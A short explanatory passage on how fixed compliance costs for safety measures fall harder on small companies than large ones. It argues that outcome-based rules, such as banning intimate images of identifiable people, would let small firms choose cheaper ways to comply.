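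Small companies worry about fixed costs. If account checks, secure logs and staff to answer complaints cost $60,000 a year, a company with 200,000 customers pays 30 cents per customer, while one with 200 customers pays $300. A law requiring these measures could therefore strengthen the largest companies without making their tools much safer. A rule that specifies the result, such as no intimate images of identifiable people, would let a small company choose a cheaper method, such as exporting only slider settings.
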